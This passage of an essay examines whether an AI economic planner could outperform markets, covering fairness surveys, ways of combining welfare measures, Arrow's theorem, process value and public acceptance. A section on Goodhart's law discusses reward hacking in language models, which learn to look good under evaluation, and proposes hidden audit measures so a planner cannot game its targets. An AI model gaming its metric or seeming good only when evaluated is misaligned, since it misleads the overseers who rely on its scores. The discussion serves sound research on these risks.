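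A planner could try to regain some of Hayek's protection by following general rules without checking who gains from them. The AI Economist's taxes were general in that every agent faced the same schedule. But only one agent ever reached the second-highest bracket, so a tax on that bracket was in practice a tax on that agent. A capable planner could use general rules to target almost anyone, and people could detect this only by examining how it chose its rules.

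### What people consider fair

Ordinary people judge prices as fair or unfair, though Hayek held that they are neither. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed Canadians by telephone about everyday business decisions. In the best-known question, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a heavy snowstorm. Of those asked, 82% called this unfair.

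Most people judged a price by comparing it with the one they were used to. They accepted a rise when the shop's own costs had gone up, but not when the shop was taking advantage of a shortage. An economist could defend the higher price during a shortage because it leaves shovels for the people who need them most and encourages shops to stock more. People judged wages in much the same way. When unemployment rose and other shops began hiring at $7 an hour, 83% said it was unfair to cut an existing employee's pay from $9 to $7, but only 27% objected to paying a new employee $7.

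McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas* reproduces another of the questions, in which a toy shop finds one last popular doll before Christmas and auctions it to its customers. About 74% called this unfair, although an auction gives the doll to whoever will pay most. They may have objected partly because some parents have more money than others.

These answers pose a problem for an AI planner that sets prices. Price Max, which is meant to match supply with demand, would raise the price of shovels after a snowstorm. People might object less if the extra $5 went to the public instead of the shop, but the survey didn't ask about that. If they objected just as much, a planner designed to set prices people consider fair would have to allow some shortages.

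*Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016) studied how people think money should be shared by giving them real money to divide. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians each decided what to pay two workers who had done a job online. At first, one worker was to get $6 and the other nothing. In the first version, a lottery had decided who would get the $6. In the second, it was to go to the worker who had done better work. In the third, luck again decided, but moving money to the other worker reduced the total.

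The cost of redistribution made little difference in either country, while the reason for the inequality mattered a great deal. Almås and colleagues used the choices to estimate how common three views of fairness were:

| View | Americans | Norwegians |
|---|---|---|
| Divide equally even if one worker did better | roughly 15% | roughly 35% |
| Accept inequality from better work but not from luck | roughly 40% | roughly 40% |
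| Accept inequality even from luck | roughly 30% | roughly 15% |

The planner in the three-household example takes 30 from the richest household and adds only 15 to the other two. If people judged economies as they judged these workers, few would mind the lost 15, and many would want to know whether the richest household had earned its lead. But that is a big assumption, because dividing $6 between strangers is very different from halving someone's income. Americans and Norwegians would also disagree about some cases even if they knew all the facts. For example, if the richest household had been lucky, more Americans would let it keep the money.

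Views like these can change. Chicago Policy Review's *The Tolerance of American Inequality* (2020) suggests encouraging Americans to see redistribution as a correction for bad luck, which might make it more popular. A planner scored on perceived fairness would have the same incentive to change people's minds as one scored on satisfied preferences. It might not need to persuade anyone. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) found in experiments that buyers used to high prices were more likely to think high prices fair. After a few winters under Price Max, people might stop objecting to the $20 shovel.

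## Combining the measures into one verdict

An economy can be fairer than another and also grow more slowly, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to combine the measures. In the three-household example, they disagree:

| Measure | Which economy does better |
|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | Neither |
| Total consumption | Market, 180 to 165 |
| Kaldor–Hicks test | Market |
| Total with Negishi weights | Market |
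| Total welfare this year | Planner if inequality aversion is above 0.54 |
| Growth | Market, 2.0% to 1.8% |
| Welfare over all time, inequality aversion of 1 | Planner if the discount rate is above 2.5% |
| Preference satisfaction | Depends on whose preferences count, and when |
| Gini coefficient | Planner, 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Poorest household | Planner, 30 to 20 |
| Equality × total | Planner, 105 to 80 |
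| Minimum of 30 each, limit of 170 in total | Planner at first, then neither |
| Desert and fair procedure | Unknown without more facts |

Counting how many measures each economy wins would be a mistake, because some of the measures are nearly the same. With only one good, for example, total consumption and the Kaldor–Hicks test always rank the two economies the same way.

In a better procedure, an evaluator first checks whether one system does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, which economists call dominance. If neither system dominates, the evaluator removes any system that violates a basic right or leaves someone below a minimum. The evaluator then weighs the remaining criteria against each other and reports which weights favour which system, instead of a single score.

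### Dominance

Suppose the criteria are total consumption, the poorest household's consumption and growth. The market does better on total consumption and growth, but the planner does better on the poorest household's consumption, so neither dominates. If the planner's economy also grew at 2.0% and left the richest household with 105, total consumption would match the market's 180 and the planner would dominate. The richest household would still consume 15 less than under the market, so the planner could dominate on these criteria without making a Pareto improvement.

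If one system beats the other on every criterion, the criteria don't need weights, but such dominance is rare when there are many criteria. If each of eleven criteria were equally likely to favour either system, independently of the others, the chance that one system would win all eleven is 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about one in a thousand.

In the 2026 simulation, the planner won under 25 random sets of weights. This is weaker than dominance, because the planner could have done worse on one of the eleven losses and still won under all 25 sets. If the sets are drawn evenly from all possible weights, only about one in a hundred puts more than half the weight on a single loss. Fernández Salguero suggests reporting dominance directly, which takes eleven simple comparisons.

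### Rights and minimums

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in output make up for any violation of rights. Fernández Salguero points out that rights may not be something that other gains can compensate for. If they aren't, he argues, the evaluator should first discard every economy that breaks a constitutional limit, then compare the rest. If the limits include the freedom to choose a job, a version of Quantity Max that assigned people to jobs would be discarded, however much it produced.

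The same test has to apply to markets. Fernández Salguero wants the evaluator to identify violations from events in each economy, such as forced labour or the seizure of property without review. For markets, his list includes exploitative contracts, discriminatory pricing and unsafe work.

Minimums work the same way. If every household must have at least 25 thousand, the market fails and the planner wins without any weighing. Both pass at a minimum of 15 thousand and both fail at 35 thousand. If both fail, that is a reason to look for a third arrangement, such as a market with higher taxes. Anyone who already knows the results can choose the winner by choosing the minimum, so evaluators should set it before they see the results.

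Under a minimum, a household on 24.9 also counts as a failure that no gain elsewhere can offset. This is reasonable when the shortfall means starvation, but much less so for most other things.

### Weights and units

Suppose both economies pass, and two criteria remain: total consumption and the poorest household's consumption. Under the planner, the total is 8.3% lower and the poorest household has 50% more. If w is the share of the weight on the poorest household, the planner wins when

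50 × w > 8.3 × (1 − w)

which means that w is above about 14%. In thousands a year, the total is 15 lower and the poorest household has 10 more. The planner then wins when

10 × w > 15 × (1 − w)

which means that w is above 60%. A legislator who gives the poorest household 30% of the weight will choose the planner if her staff work in percentages and the market if they work in thousands.

The two thresholds describe the same trade-off. The planner's economy has 15 thousand less in total and 10 thousand more for the poorest household, so it ranks higher if an extra thousand for that household is worth more than 1.5 thousand of total consumption. Because this exchange rate is the same in any units, it is better to ask the legislator how much total consumption she would give up for an extra thousand for the poorest household than to ask her for a weight.

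Percentages aren't a neutral unit either, because the threshold depends on which figures serve as the baseline. If the baseline is the planner's figures instead of the market's, the market's total is 9.1% higher and its poorest household has 33% less, which raises the threshold from 14% to 21%.

Analysts often rescale each criterion so that the best economy gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With two economies, the threshold is then always 50%, however large the differences are. Suppose we add a third economy with total consumption of 100 and 25 for its poorest household, which is worse than the planner's economy on both criteria. The gap between the market and the planner on total consumption shrinks from 1 to about 0.19, and the threshold falls to 16%, so an economy that nobody would choose has changed the comparison between the other two. The United Nations avoids this in its Human Development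 Index by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy.

The 2026 simulation also has a units problem, because the scales of its eleven losses are arbitrary, as Fernández Salguero acknowledges. A loss that varies between 0 and 1 will affect the combined result more than one that varies within a narrower range, even if both have the same weight.

### Win regions

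A win region is the set of weights for which one system comes out ahead. In the two-criterion comparison, the planner's win region is every weight above 14% when the units are percentages, or above 60% when they are thousands. Reporting the region lets readers who disagree about values each find the verdict for their own weights.

Fernández Salguero proposes calculating these regions exactly instead of drawing weights at random. The total loss in his simulation is a weighted sum, so the planner wins whenever

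w₁(p₁ − m₁) + w₂(p₂ − m₂) + … + w₁₁(p₁₁ − m₁₁) < 0

where the w's are the weights, the p's are the planner's losses and the m's are the market's. The boundary of the win region is where this sum equals zero. With two criteria the boundary is a point, and with three it is a straight line across a triangle. With eleven it is a flat surface in ten dimensions, which is hard to picture but easy for a computer to handle. It would show exactly which priorities, if any, make the planner lose.

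The size of a win region is less informative than it looks because it depends on the units in which the criteria are measured. Suppose growth is added as a third criterion in the three-household example, and is 10% lower under the planner. The planner then wins for 71% of all possible combinations of weights if differences are measured in percentages, but for only 39% if they are measured in thousands and percentage points. Neither figure is the probability that the planner is better. It is more useful to check whether the weights that people would actually defend fall inside the win region.

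### Minimax regret

Fernández Salguero also suggests minimax regret, which uses no weights. A system's regret on a metric is how far it falls short of the best system on that metric. The evaluator calculates each system's regret on every metric that someone might reasonably hold, then chooses the system whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose people disagree only about inequality aversion. Atkinson's measure, the equal level of consumption that would produce the same welfare, gives these regrets in thousands:

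| Inequality aversion | Regret from choosing the market | Regret from choosing the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 5.8 | 0 |

If reasonable values run from 0 to 1, the rule picks the market, because the market's largest regret is 3.7 and the planner's is 5.0. If they run from 0 to 1.3, the market's largest regret rises to 5.8 and the rule picks the planner. The rule suits someone who has no idea which metric is right and wants to avoid a serious mistake by any of them. But a single extreme view can decide the result, so people would argue about which metrics count as reasonable instead of how to weight them.

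### Letting the criteria vote

A third way to avoid weights is to let each criterion cast one vote. Suppose three criteria rank three economies:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | Market | Pigovian Max | Price Max |
| Equality | Pigovian Max | Price Max | Market |
| Environment | Price Max | Market | Pigovian Max |

The market beats Pigovian Max by two votes to one, Pigovian Max beats Price Max, and Price Max beats the market. These majority preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century can also happen with human voters.

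In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
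- No single voter always determines the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tests of AI models, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as voters. It uses a benchmark covering 23 language models and 57 school and university subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on most, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most. The researchers found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for them, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons go in circles.

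Averaging each model's ranks avoids circular rankings but breaks the condition that the order of two options should depend only on those two. When Gordienko and colleagues added one weak model to a ranking of fifteen, two models near the top changed places. Adding the third economy had a similar effect on the threshold between the market and the planner.

The theorem requires at least three options, so it doesn't apply to a choice between one market and one planner. But a realistic choice would include today's market, a market with better taxes, and several kinds of planner.

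Suppose the economies can be lined up from least to most planned, and each criterion has a single best point on that line, with results getting steadily worse on either side. An odd number of criteria then gives a consistent majority ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that this pattern held in every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or about 41%. Nobody has shown that it holds for economies.

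Another way out is to use more information than rankings, which treat a 50% gain for the poorest household the same as a 1% gain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, knowing how strongly each voter prefers something doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between voters. When the voters are criteria, comparing them means deciding how much growth is worth how much equality, so voting still requires exchange rates.

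The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral criteria. Voters can change their minds, so a voting method has to work for any combination of rankings, but a criterion such as equality can rank a given set of economies in only one way. This is a good reply for a single comparison, but it is less convincing for a metric that a planner will apply for decades to economies nobody has yet imagined, because its designers can't know which combinations of rankings will come up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists no longer read the theorem as purely negative and instead study what becomes possible when some of its assumptions are relaxed.

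### Values without a common scale

Some supporters and some opponents of planning object to the search for one metric, because they think values such as security, beauty and freedom have no common unit.

Mises set out to refute Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who worked on a plan for Bavaria's economy in 1919. Neurath asked whether to save coal or human labour. Using more coal spares today's workers, but people in the future might freeze if nobody finds another source of heat. He thought no calculation in money could settle this. He wanted planners to describe several complete plans in physical terms, such as homes, food and hours of work, and leave the choice between them to politics.

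The economic historian Aaron Benanav develops this idea in *Beyond capitalism* (2026). Consumers would spend credits, firms would use a separate currency of points, and elected boards would decide on investment in each sector, judging its returns by cleaner energy, better care, material security and shorter working hours. Markets would continue under different rules. In his talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), Benanav favours procedures that still work when people permanently disagree about the way forward.

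Evgeny Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, replies to Benanav from the left that efficiency would again become the dominant criterion. Benanav's firms would have budgets and could go into receivership, so they would have to justify care and sustainability in terms of cost. Morozov also complains that values set by a distant committee no longer feel like people's own. This complaint would apply at least as strongly to an AI's objective function.

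Hayek agreed with Neurath that a society has no single scale of ends, but he used this to argue for markets. A baker who campaigns against hunting can sell bread to a hunter, and each can spend the gains on a purpose the other dislikes. A central plan would have to rank the two purposes, while a market lets people pursue both. Hayek therefore denied that a market order as a whole has a goal it could reach or miss.

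If Hayek was right, "outperforms markets" has no meaning for society as a whole. But he also suggested that a good society gives a person picked at random the best possible chance of achieving their own aims. A planner could in principle do better than markets by this standard, which resembles Harsanyi's lottery.

### Choices imply trade-offs

The usual reply to people who reject a common scale is that they still make trade-offs, even if they refuse to state them. Suppose a board can afford either better care for 2,000 people or wind turbines that prevent 300,000 tonnes of emissions, and it chooses care. It has treated one person's care as worth at least 150 tonnes. The next month, with the same budget, it chooses turbines that prevent 200,000 tonnes over better care for another 2,000 people, so it has now treated one person's care as worth at most 100 tonnes. If it had bought the turbines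 in the first month and the care in the second, it would have helped just as many people and prevented 100,000 more tonnes.

Such losses can be large. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money between its existing safety and health programmes.

Benanav partly accepts that choices reveal priorities. Morozov quotes him as writing that social values emerge through the pattern of investments, which reveals what the boards and the public consider most important. An AI planner would make so many choices that auditors could calculate its exchange rates between the measures quite precisely, even if nobody wrote them down.

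However, choosing one thing over another doesn't prove that the chooser thinks it better. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Someone might think neither career better than the other, even if lawyers' salaries were slightly higher. They still have to choose, but their choice doesn't show exactly how much of one value they would trade for another.

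A metric can use a range of exchange rates instead of an exact one. Suppose people think an extra thousand for the poorest household is worth between 1.2 and 2 thousand of total consumption. If the planner gives up 1.5 thousand of total consumption for each extra thousand, its rate falls within the range and there is no verdict. If it lost only 10 thousand in total, its rate would be 1, and it would beat the market at every value in the range. Some comparisons can therefore be settled even if Neurath and Hayek are right that no exact scale exists.

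### Four numbers for a legislature to set

If a planner needs trade-offs, somebody has to choose them. Parson thinks that four parameters might come close to specifying Max's goal:

- inequality aversion
- a discount rate
- risk aversion, which determines how much to sacrifice for protection against bad outcomes
- the weight of material consumption against non-economic goods, such as a healthy environment

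He expects the last to be the main control on the size of the economy, because production always does some environmental damage. A less ambitious Max might not need all this. It could correct for pollution and market power and then split the gains from each trade equally between buyer and seller. Parson thinks this might not require an explicit formula for social welfare. But Max would still have to price pollution, and adding up what people would pay to avoid it gives the rich more influence.

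The parameters also interact. Assume that consumption in the three-household example keeps growing at 2.0% and 1.8% forever. The discount rate at which the planner starts to win over all time then depends on inequality aversion:

| Inequality aversion | Planner wins if the discount rate is above |
|---|---|
| 0.54 or less | No rate is high enough |
| 0.75 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 1.3 | 1.0% |
| 1.6 or more | About zero |

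Higher inequality aversion favors the planner. It raises the value of the poorest household's extra consumption, and it lowers the value of the market's faster growth, because that growth goes to households that will be richer by then.

Parson would let a legislature write the values into law and revise them from time to time. He also considers election campaigns, juries of randomly chosen citizens, or an expert agency working under aims set by the legislature. Each could work, but voting on the parameters separately can produce a strange result:

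| Legislator | Inequality aversion | Discount rate | Implied choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.5% | Market |
| B | 0.75 | 3% | Market |
| C | 1.3 | 2% | Planner |
| Middle value | 1.3 | 2% | Planner |

Two of the three legislators hold values that favour the market, but the middle values favour the planner. The legislators would do better to see what each complete set of values implies before they vote.

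Parson thinks the biggest risk is capture, in which some group changes Max's goal to its own advantage. Max is supposed to stop firms from profiting through market power, but control of its goal would be worth far more than control of any market. A lobbyist seeking a favour from regulators today may have to win over several agencies, while with Max there would be only one target.

Limiting the political decision to four broad numbers helps, because no discount rate favours one particular company. But many technical steps lie between those numbers and the price of coal. If a mining firm persuaded Max's engineers to halve their estimate of the harm from a tonne of coal, the tax on that harm would also halve, and all four numbers would stay the same. Parson recommends transparency, vigilance and a way for people harmed by Max's decisions to seek redress, which are sensible but rather weak protections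 when a firm could gain so much.

### Why planners win on their own metrics

A planner's win over a market is unsurprising when the planner was designed to maximise the metric used to judge them, because nobody designs a market to do that. The AI Economist, for example, trained its tax planner on the same score it used to compare that planner with other taxes. The planner in Fernández Salguero's simulation had a similar advantage because its rule of putting essential goods first matched the scoring.

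Winning on the metric is still an achievement if the metric captures what people want, but the danger is Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later said more generally that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

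Soviet planning produced many examples of targets met in ways that defeated their purpose. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted their output in tonnes. The same year, Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the Ryazan region, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat from other regions, and deliveries collapsed the next year.

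Market economies have this problem too. To meet sales targets, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Customers could at least move to another bank, but people under a single planner can't easily switch to another.

In these cases people cheated their superiors. An AI planner could go wrong without anyone cheating, because any metric contains errors and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. The true value of a plan that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points above average. If errors are occasionally enormous, nearly all of the top score among billions of plans may be error. The unlimited computing power that Parson gives Max would make this worse.

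Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated something similar with language models. They used one AI model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers to get high ratings from the smaller models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that, past a certain point, optimising for an imperfect measure can lower performance on the better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that in such failures the system usually learns to look good under evaluation rather than visibly collapsing.

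Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how hard they optimise, because nobody can tell in advance when optimising a metric will start to make results worse. They think it plausible that strong optimisation does this by default. That seems too strong, since the effect depends on how the metric's errors are distributed, and being unable to rule out a disaster isn't evidence that one will happen. But a country can't rerun its economy if the metric fails, so it has good reason to be cautious.

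### Measures the planner was not given

The best test of a planner is how it does on measures it wasn't told to improve. Suppose a planner maximises equality times total consumption and changes three households' consumption from 30, 45 and 90 to 32, 46 and 50. Its score rises from 105 to 110, but an auditor who tracked total consumption would immediately see that it had fallen from 165 to 128.

Infant mortality served this purpose for the Soviet Union. Official figures showed it rising in the early 1970s, while output was still growing. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd used this as evidence that the Soviet system was in decline. Some of the rise may have come from better recording of deaths, and the government stopped publishing the figures after 1974, so auditors need to collect their own data.

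Good measures for this purpose are hard to improve without helping people. They might include sleep, waiting times for repairs, and how many people want to emigrate. The auditors should apply them to the market as well. If the planner leads by 30% on its target but trails on most of these measures, its lead is probably due more to the target than to better economic performance.

These measures only work if the planner isn't optimizing for them, but the public has a right to know how officials judge the economy. Officials could compromise by publishing a list of a hundred measures and drawing ten at random at the end of each year. The planner couldn't predict which ten would count, so it would have little to gain by concentrating on a few.

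## Asking people whether they would accept the planner

Auditors can check what a planner achieves, but their measures don't show whether people would want to live under it. Researchers could ask thousands of people, "Would you accept an AI planner that outperformed markets?" and learn very little, because each respondent has to decide what "outperformed" means.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes, half of them imagining a richer economy and half a more equal one. If the actual planner makes the economy more equal but slower to grow, as in the three-household example, it may have only 30 supporters. The people who say no may also have different reasons. One thinks an economy can't be better if she loses her freedom to trade, another doubts that any computer could run an economy, and a third expects to pay more tax.

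Two people who both value markets for their own sake could also give opposite answers. One counts free exchange as part of how well an economy performs, so she can say yes, because a planner that outperforms markets must already have made up for any loss of free exchange. The other says no because he takes the question to be about incomes and growth.

### Questions that state the metric

A better survey would ask a separate question for each criterion. Every question would start from the same baseline, perhaps today's market, taxes, benefits and regulations, but with shoppers and firms able to use AI as good as the planner's. It would also specify what the planner controls. For example, the planner might set the prices firms pay each other, while people still choose their own jobs and purchases. Each question would describe one improvement and what people would give up to get it.

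| Criterion | What improves under the planner | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | The total is 5% higher | The poorest tenth of households have 5% less |
| The worst off | The poorest tenth have 50% more | The richest tenth have 25% less |
| Growth | 2.3% a year instead of 2.0% | Everyone has 3% less at first and catches up after about ten years |
| Preference satisfaction | Most people prefer it after ten years | People whose tastes don't change |
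| Fair procedure | Fraud and price-fixing fall by half | Honest firms have to open their accounts to the planner |
| How decisions are made | Nothing, since everyone consumes exactly what they do now | Firms can no longer set their own prices |

Researchers could ask each question in two versions, one in which parliament can end the arrangement after five years and one in which the change is permanent. Twelve questions would tire people, so each respondent might answer three or four. The survey should also tell people roughly how rich or poor their household is compared with others, because many rich and poor people wrongly believe they are near the middle.

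If someone would accept the planner to help the worst off but not to increase growth, we learn something about her values that we couldn't have learned from a yes to the original question.

### Putting the three households to a vote

If the three households voted based on what they would consume this year, the planner would win two to one, because only the richest household would consume less. But a vote ignores the size of gains and losses. The planner would also win if it gave the two poorer households an extra 100 a year each and took 60 thousand from the richest.

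The result also depends on which year's consumption the households vote on. Because consumption grows faster under the market, the middle household's 12.5% gain from the planner disappears after about 60 years. If the households voted on what their descendants would consume in 70 years, the middle one would vote for the market, which would win two to one. The number of voters in each household matters too. If the richest household is a couple and the other two are single people, the vote on this year's consumption is a tie.

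### When the results are the same

The last question in the table describes a planner that leaves everyone's consumption unchanged. Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, imagines a more extreme case, in which a dictator makes every decision about production and allocation and brings about exactly the result a competitive market would have produced. A woman in this economy does the same work for the same income and buys the same goods as before. Sen thinks she may still have very good reason to prefer the market, because there she chose these things instead of following orders.

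He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about. The dictator and the market lead to the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. A preference between them reflects process value, the value people place on how decisions are made, apart from the results.

Sen complains that economists praise markets for raising incomes but forget that stopping people from trading is itself a loss to them. He quotes John Hicks, who thought that for the classical economists the efficiency of economic freedom was "no more than a secondary support" for a wider principle of non-interference. Sen thinks a government may restrict a trade that does enough harm to others, but it should count the restriction as a loss.

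His main historical example is American slavery. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaves' consumption compared fairly well with that of free farm labourers. After abolition, planters tried to rebuild their work gangs by offering wages more than double what the workers had received as slaves, but generally failed. Other historians have strongly disputed Fogel and Engerman's picture of how slaves lived. The example also doesn't isolate process value, because gang labour was exhausting and people had every reason to fear the men who ran it. It still shows that people may refuse a very large rise in income to avoid working under someone's command.

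Even Karl Marx, a critic of markets, shared this concern. Sen notes that Marx thought workers under capitalism had gained something real by becoming free to change employers. Pigovian Max would preserve that freedom, but a Quantity Max that assigned people to jobs would not. The loss of process value is therefore a much stronger objection to some planners than to others.

Process value could even favour a planner. In a 1997 paper, Sen described a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair but wouldn't rush to take it himself. Similarly, some people might prefer a planner to allocate scarce hospital beds so that patients don't have to outbid each other.

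### Winning on every result and still losing

If a metric includes the value of making one's own bargains, a planner can do better than the market on every other measure and still do worse overall. Suppose the planner gave the three households 21, 42 and 126 thousand, which is 5% more than each has under the market, with the same growth. This is a Pareto improvement if only consumption counts. But if each household values making its own bargains as much as 8% more consumption, the poorest would regard the market's 20 thousand as worth 21.6 thousand and prefer it to the planner's 21 thousand.

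With the example's usual figures, the planner's lead over the market in this year's welfare, measured by logarithms, is worth about as much as an 8% rise in everyone's consumption. The market would therefore be better if households valued market choice at more than about 8% of their consumption.

If someone gives this value no limit, no planner can outperform markets by their standard, whatever it achieves. This is a coherent moral position, but no evidence about planners could bear on it. If the value is limited, the metric has to count only the choices people actually have in the market. A worker in a town with one employer has little freedom to bargain, and a planner that attracted a second employer would increase it.

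### Other reasons to refuse

Someone who turns down a planner with better results may care about nothing except results. The simplest explanation is that she doesn't believe the claim. Suppose a survey promises her 10% more consumption. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the planner delivers this and a 25% chance that it goes badly wrong and leaves her with 40% less. On average she expects

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5

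so she says no. If voters could restore the market after a year, her answer would probably be different. Over ten years, she would expect to lose 2.5% of a year's consumption in the first year, then gain an average of 7.5% in each of the other nine, because the planner would stay only if it worked. Her total gain would be about 65% of a year's consumption. She refuses a permanent planner and accepts a reversible one without any attachment to markets.

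She may also doubt that anyone could reverse it. A planner that controls firms' incomes could strongly discourage opposition, and anyone who captured the planner would have reason to use that power. People who refuse for this reason value markets partly because markets spread power among many owners. This reason is instrumental, but it has nothing to do with how many goods markets produce.

Others expect to lose, as the richest household does in the example. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them, because they don't know who will gain. Suppose 40 workers out of 100 know that a planner would raise their pay by 5. Among the other 60 workers, 20 would gain 5 and 40 would lose 5, but none knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects an average loss of about 1.7 and votes against, so the planner loses by 60 votes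 to 40. If the planner took over anyway, 60 workers would gain and would then vote to keep it.

A yes to the planner is ambiguous too. Someone might accept it because she thinks buying and selling make people selfish, and she might still accept it if it made everyone slightly poorer. Her answer would reflect an intrinsic dislike of markets, but the survey would classify her as someone who cares about results.

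### What people pay to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that the large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake, beyond what it earned them.

In the experiment, a principal started with the right to make a decision and could hand it over to an agent. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort gave the project a better chance of success. The principal named the least effort she would accept from the agent to hand over the right. If the agent had chosen at least that much, he received the right, and otherwise she kept it. Her minimum therefore revealed the level of effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

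At that point, both options are gambles with known odds and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the principal stated the certain sum that each gamble was worth to her when neither carried a decision right. If she cared only about money, the two sums should have been equal. On average, the gamble that matched letting the agent decide was worth about 17% more. So a principal who valued the gamble from keeping control at 100 typically wanted one worth about 117 before she gave up control.

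This method accounts for people's attitudes to risk, because they affect both valuations. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found a similar effect in 2014 with a simpler experiment. Participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

Both estimates are at or above the 8% at which the market would overtake the planner in the three-household example, so process value is large enough to affect the verdict. But it would be a mistake to put 17% straight into the metric, because the participants gave up control to another person in a short experiment with small stakes, and the principal's right included power over a project that affected the agent's pay. Markets give people control over their own purchases but very little over prices or whether their employer closes, so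 a worker who loses her job when a factory moves abroad might not feel that the market gave her a choice.

### Paying for kidneys

Another way to detect intrinsic valuing is to make the results better and see who changes their mind. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) did this for payments to kidney donors, which the United States bans. They asked 2,666 American adults whether they would support such payments.

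Each respondent considered one of eight systems, chosen at random. The systems differed in whether donors received cash or a noncash benefit such as tax credits, whether the payment was worth $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. The respondent compared this system with the existing ban under five assumptions about how many more transplants the system would produce.

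Even with no extra transplants, 57% supported payment, and support rose to about 70% when the system met the entire demand for kidneys. Most individuals, however, didn't respond to the number of transplants at all:

- 46% supported payment at every level.
- 21% opposed it at every level.
- 18% opposed it when the gain was small and supported it when the gain was large enough.

The design follows from a simple model. In slightly simpler notation than Elias and colleagues use, a person supports the new system if

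a + b × Q > 0

where Q is the number of extra transplants, b is how much the person values each one, and a is how much they like or dislike the system apart from its results. Someone with a negative a and a positive b changes sides once Q is greater than −a / b. If a is negative enough, no possible number of transplants will persuade them. A person could also have a positive a and a negative b. Applied to planning, this might describe someone who welcomes a little help from an AI but becomes more worried the more it achieves.

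Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did. That gap is slightly larger than the difference in support between no extra transplants and enough for everybody. Respondents worried that patients with more money would get the kidneys. Neither the size of the payment nor whether it was in cash affected support.

People can state opinions they wouldn't give up money for, so the researchers also offered people money for agreeing to a donation to a foundation that supports compensating donors. Only 21% of those who had opposed payment at every level agreed, compared with 43% of everyone else. The opponents were more willing to give up money for their view, which suggests that many of them held it sincerely.

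These results show that intrinsic objections can apply to markets as well as planners, since the 21% refused to let people pay for something. They don't show how many people would reject an economic planner whatever it delivered. A survey to measure that should offer some very large gains. Meeting all demand is a natural upper limit for kidneys, but consumption has no such limit, so someone who refuses a 10% gain may refuse any gain or may just want 20%.

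### A vote that the AI won

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), participants voted on an AI's policy after playing under it for a while. Researchers at DeepMind and three universities had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three all received the same number as one another, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them.

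The AI's task was to find a rule that people would vote for. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier players. They had the AI try out rules on these simulated players and rewarded it for winning their votes. Then they recruited new people, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid stage.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
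|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The same amount to everyone | 66% |
| Own returns | 1.6 times what each player put in | 61% |
| Relative contributions | By the share of their own coins that players put in | 55% |
| A rule trained on selfish simulated players | Mostly to the poorer players when coins are unequal | 57% |
| Trained human referees | As the referee decides each round | 63% |

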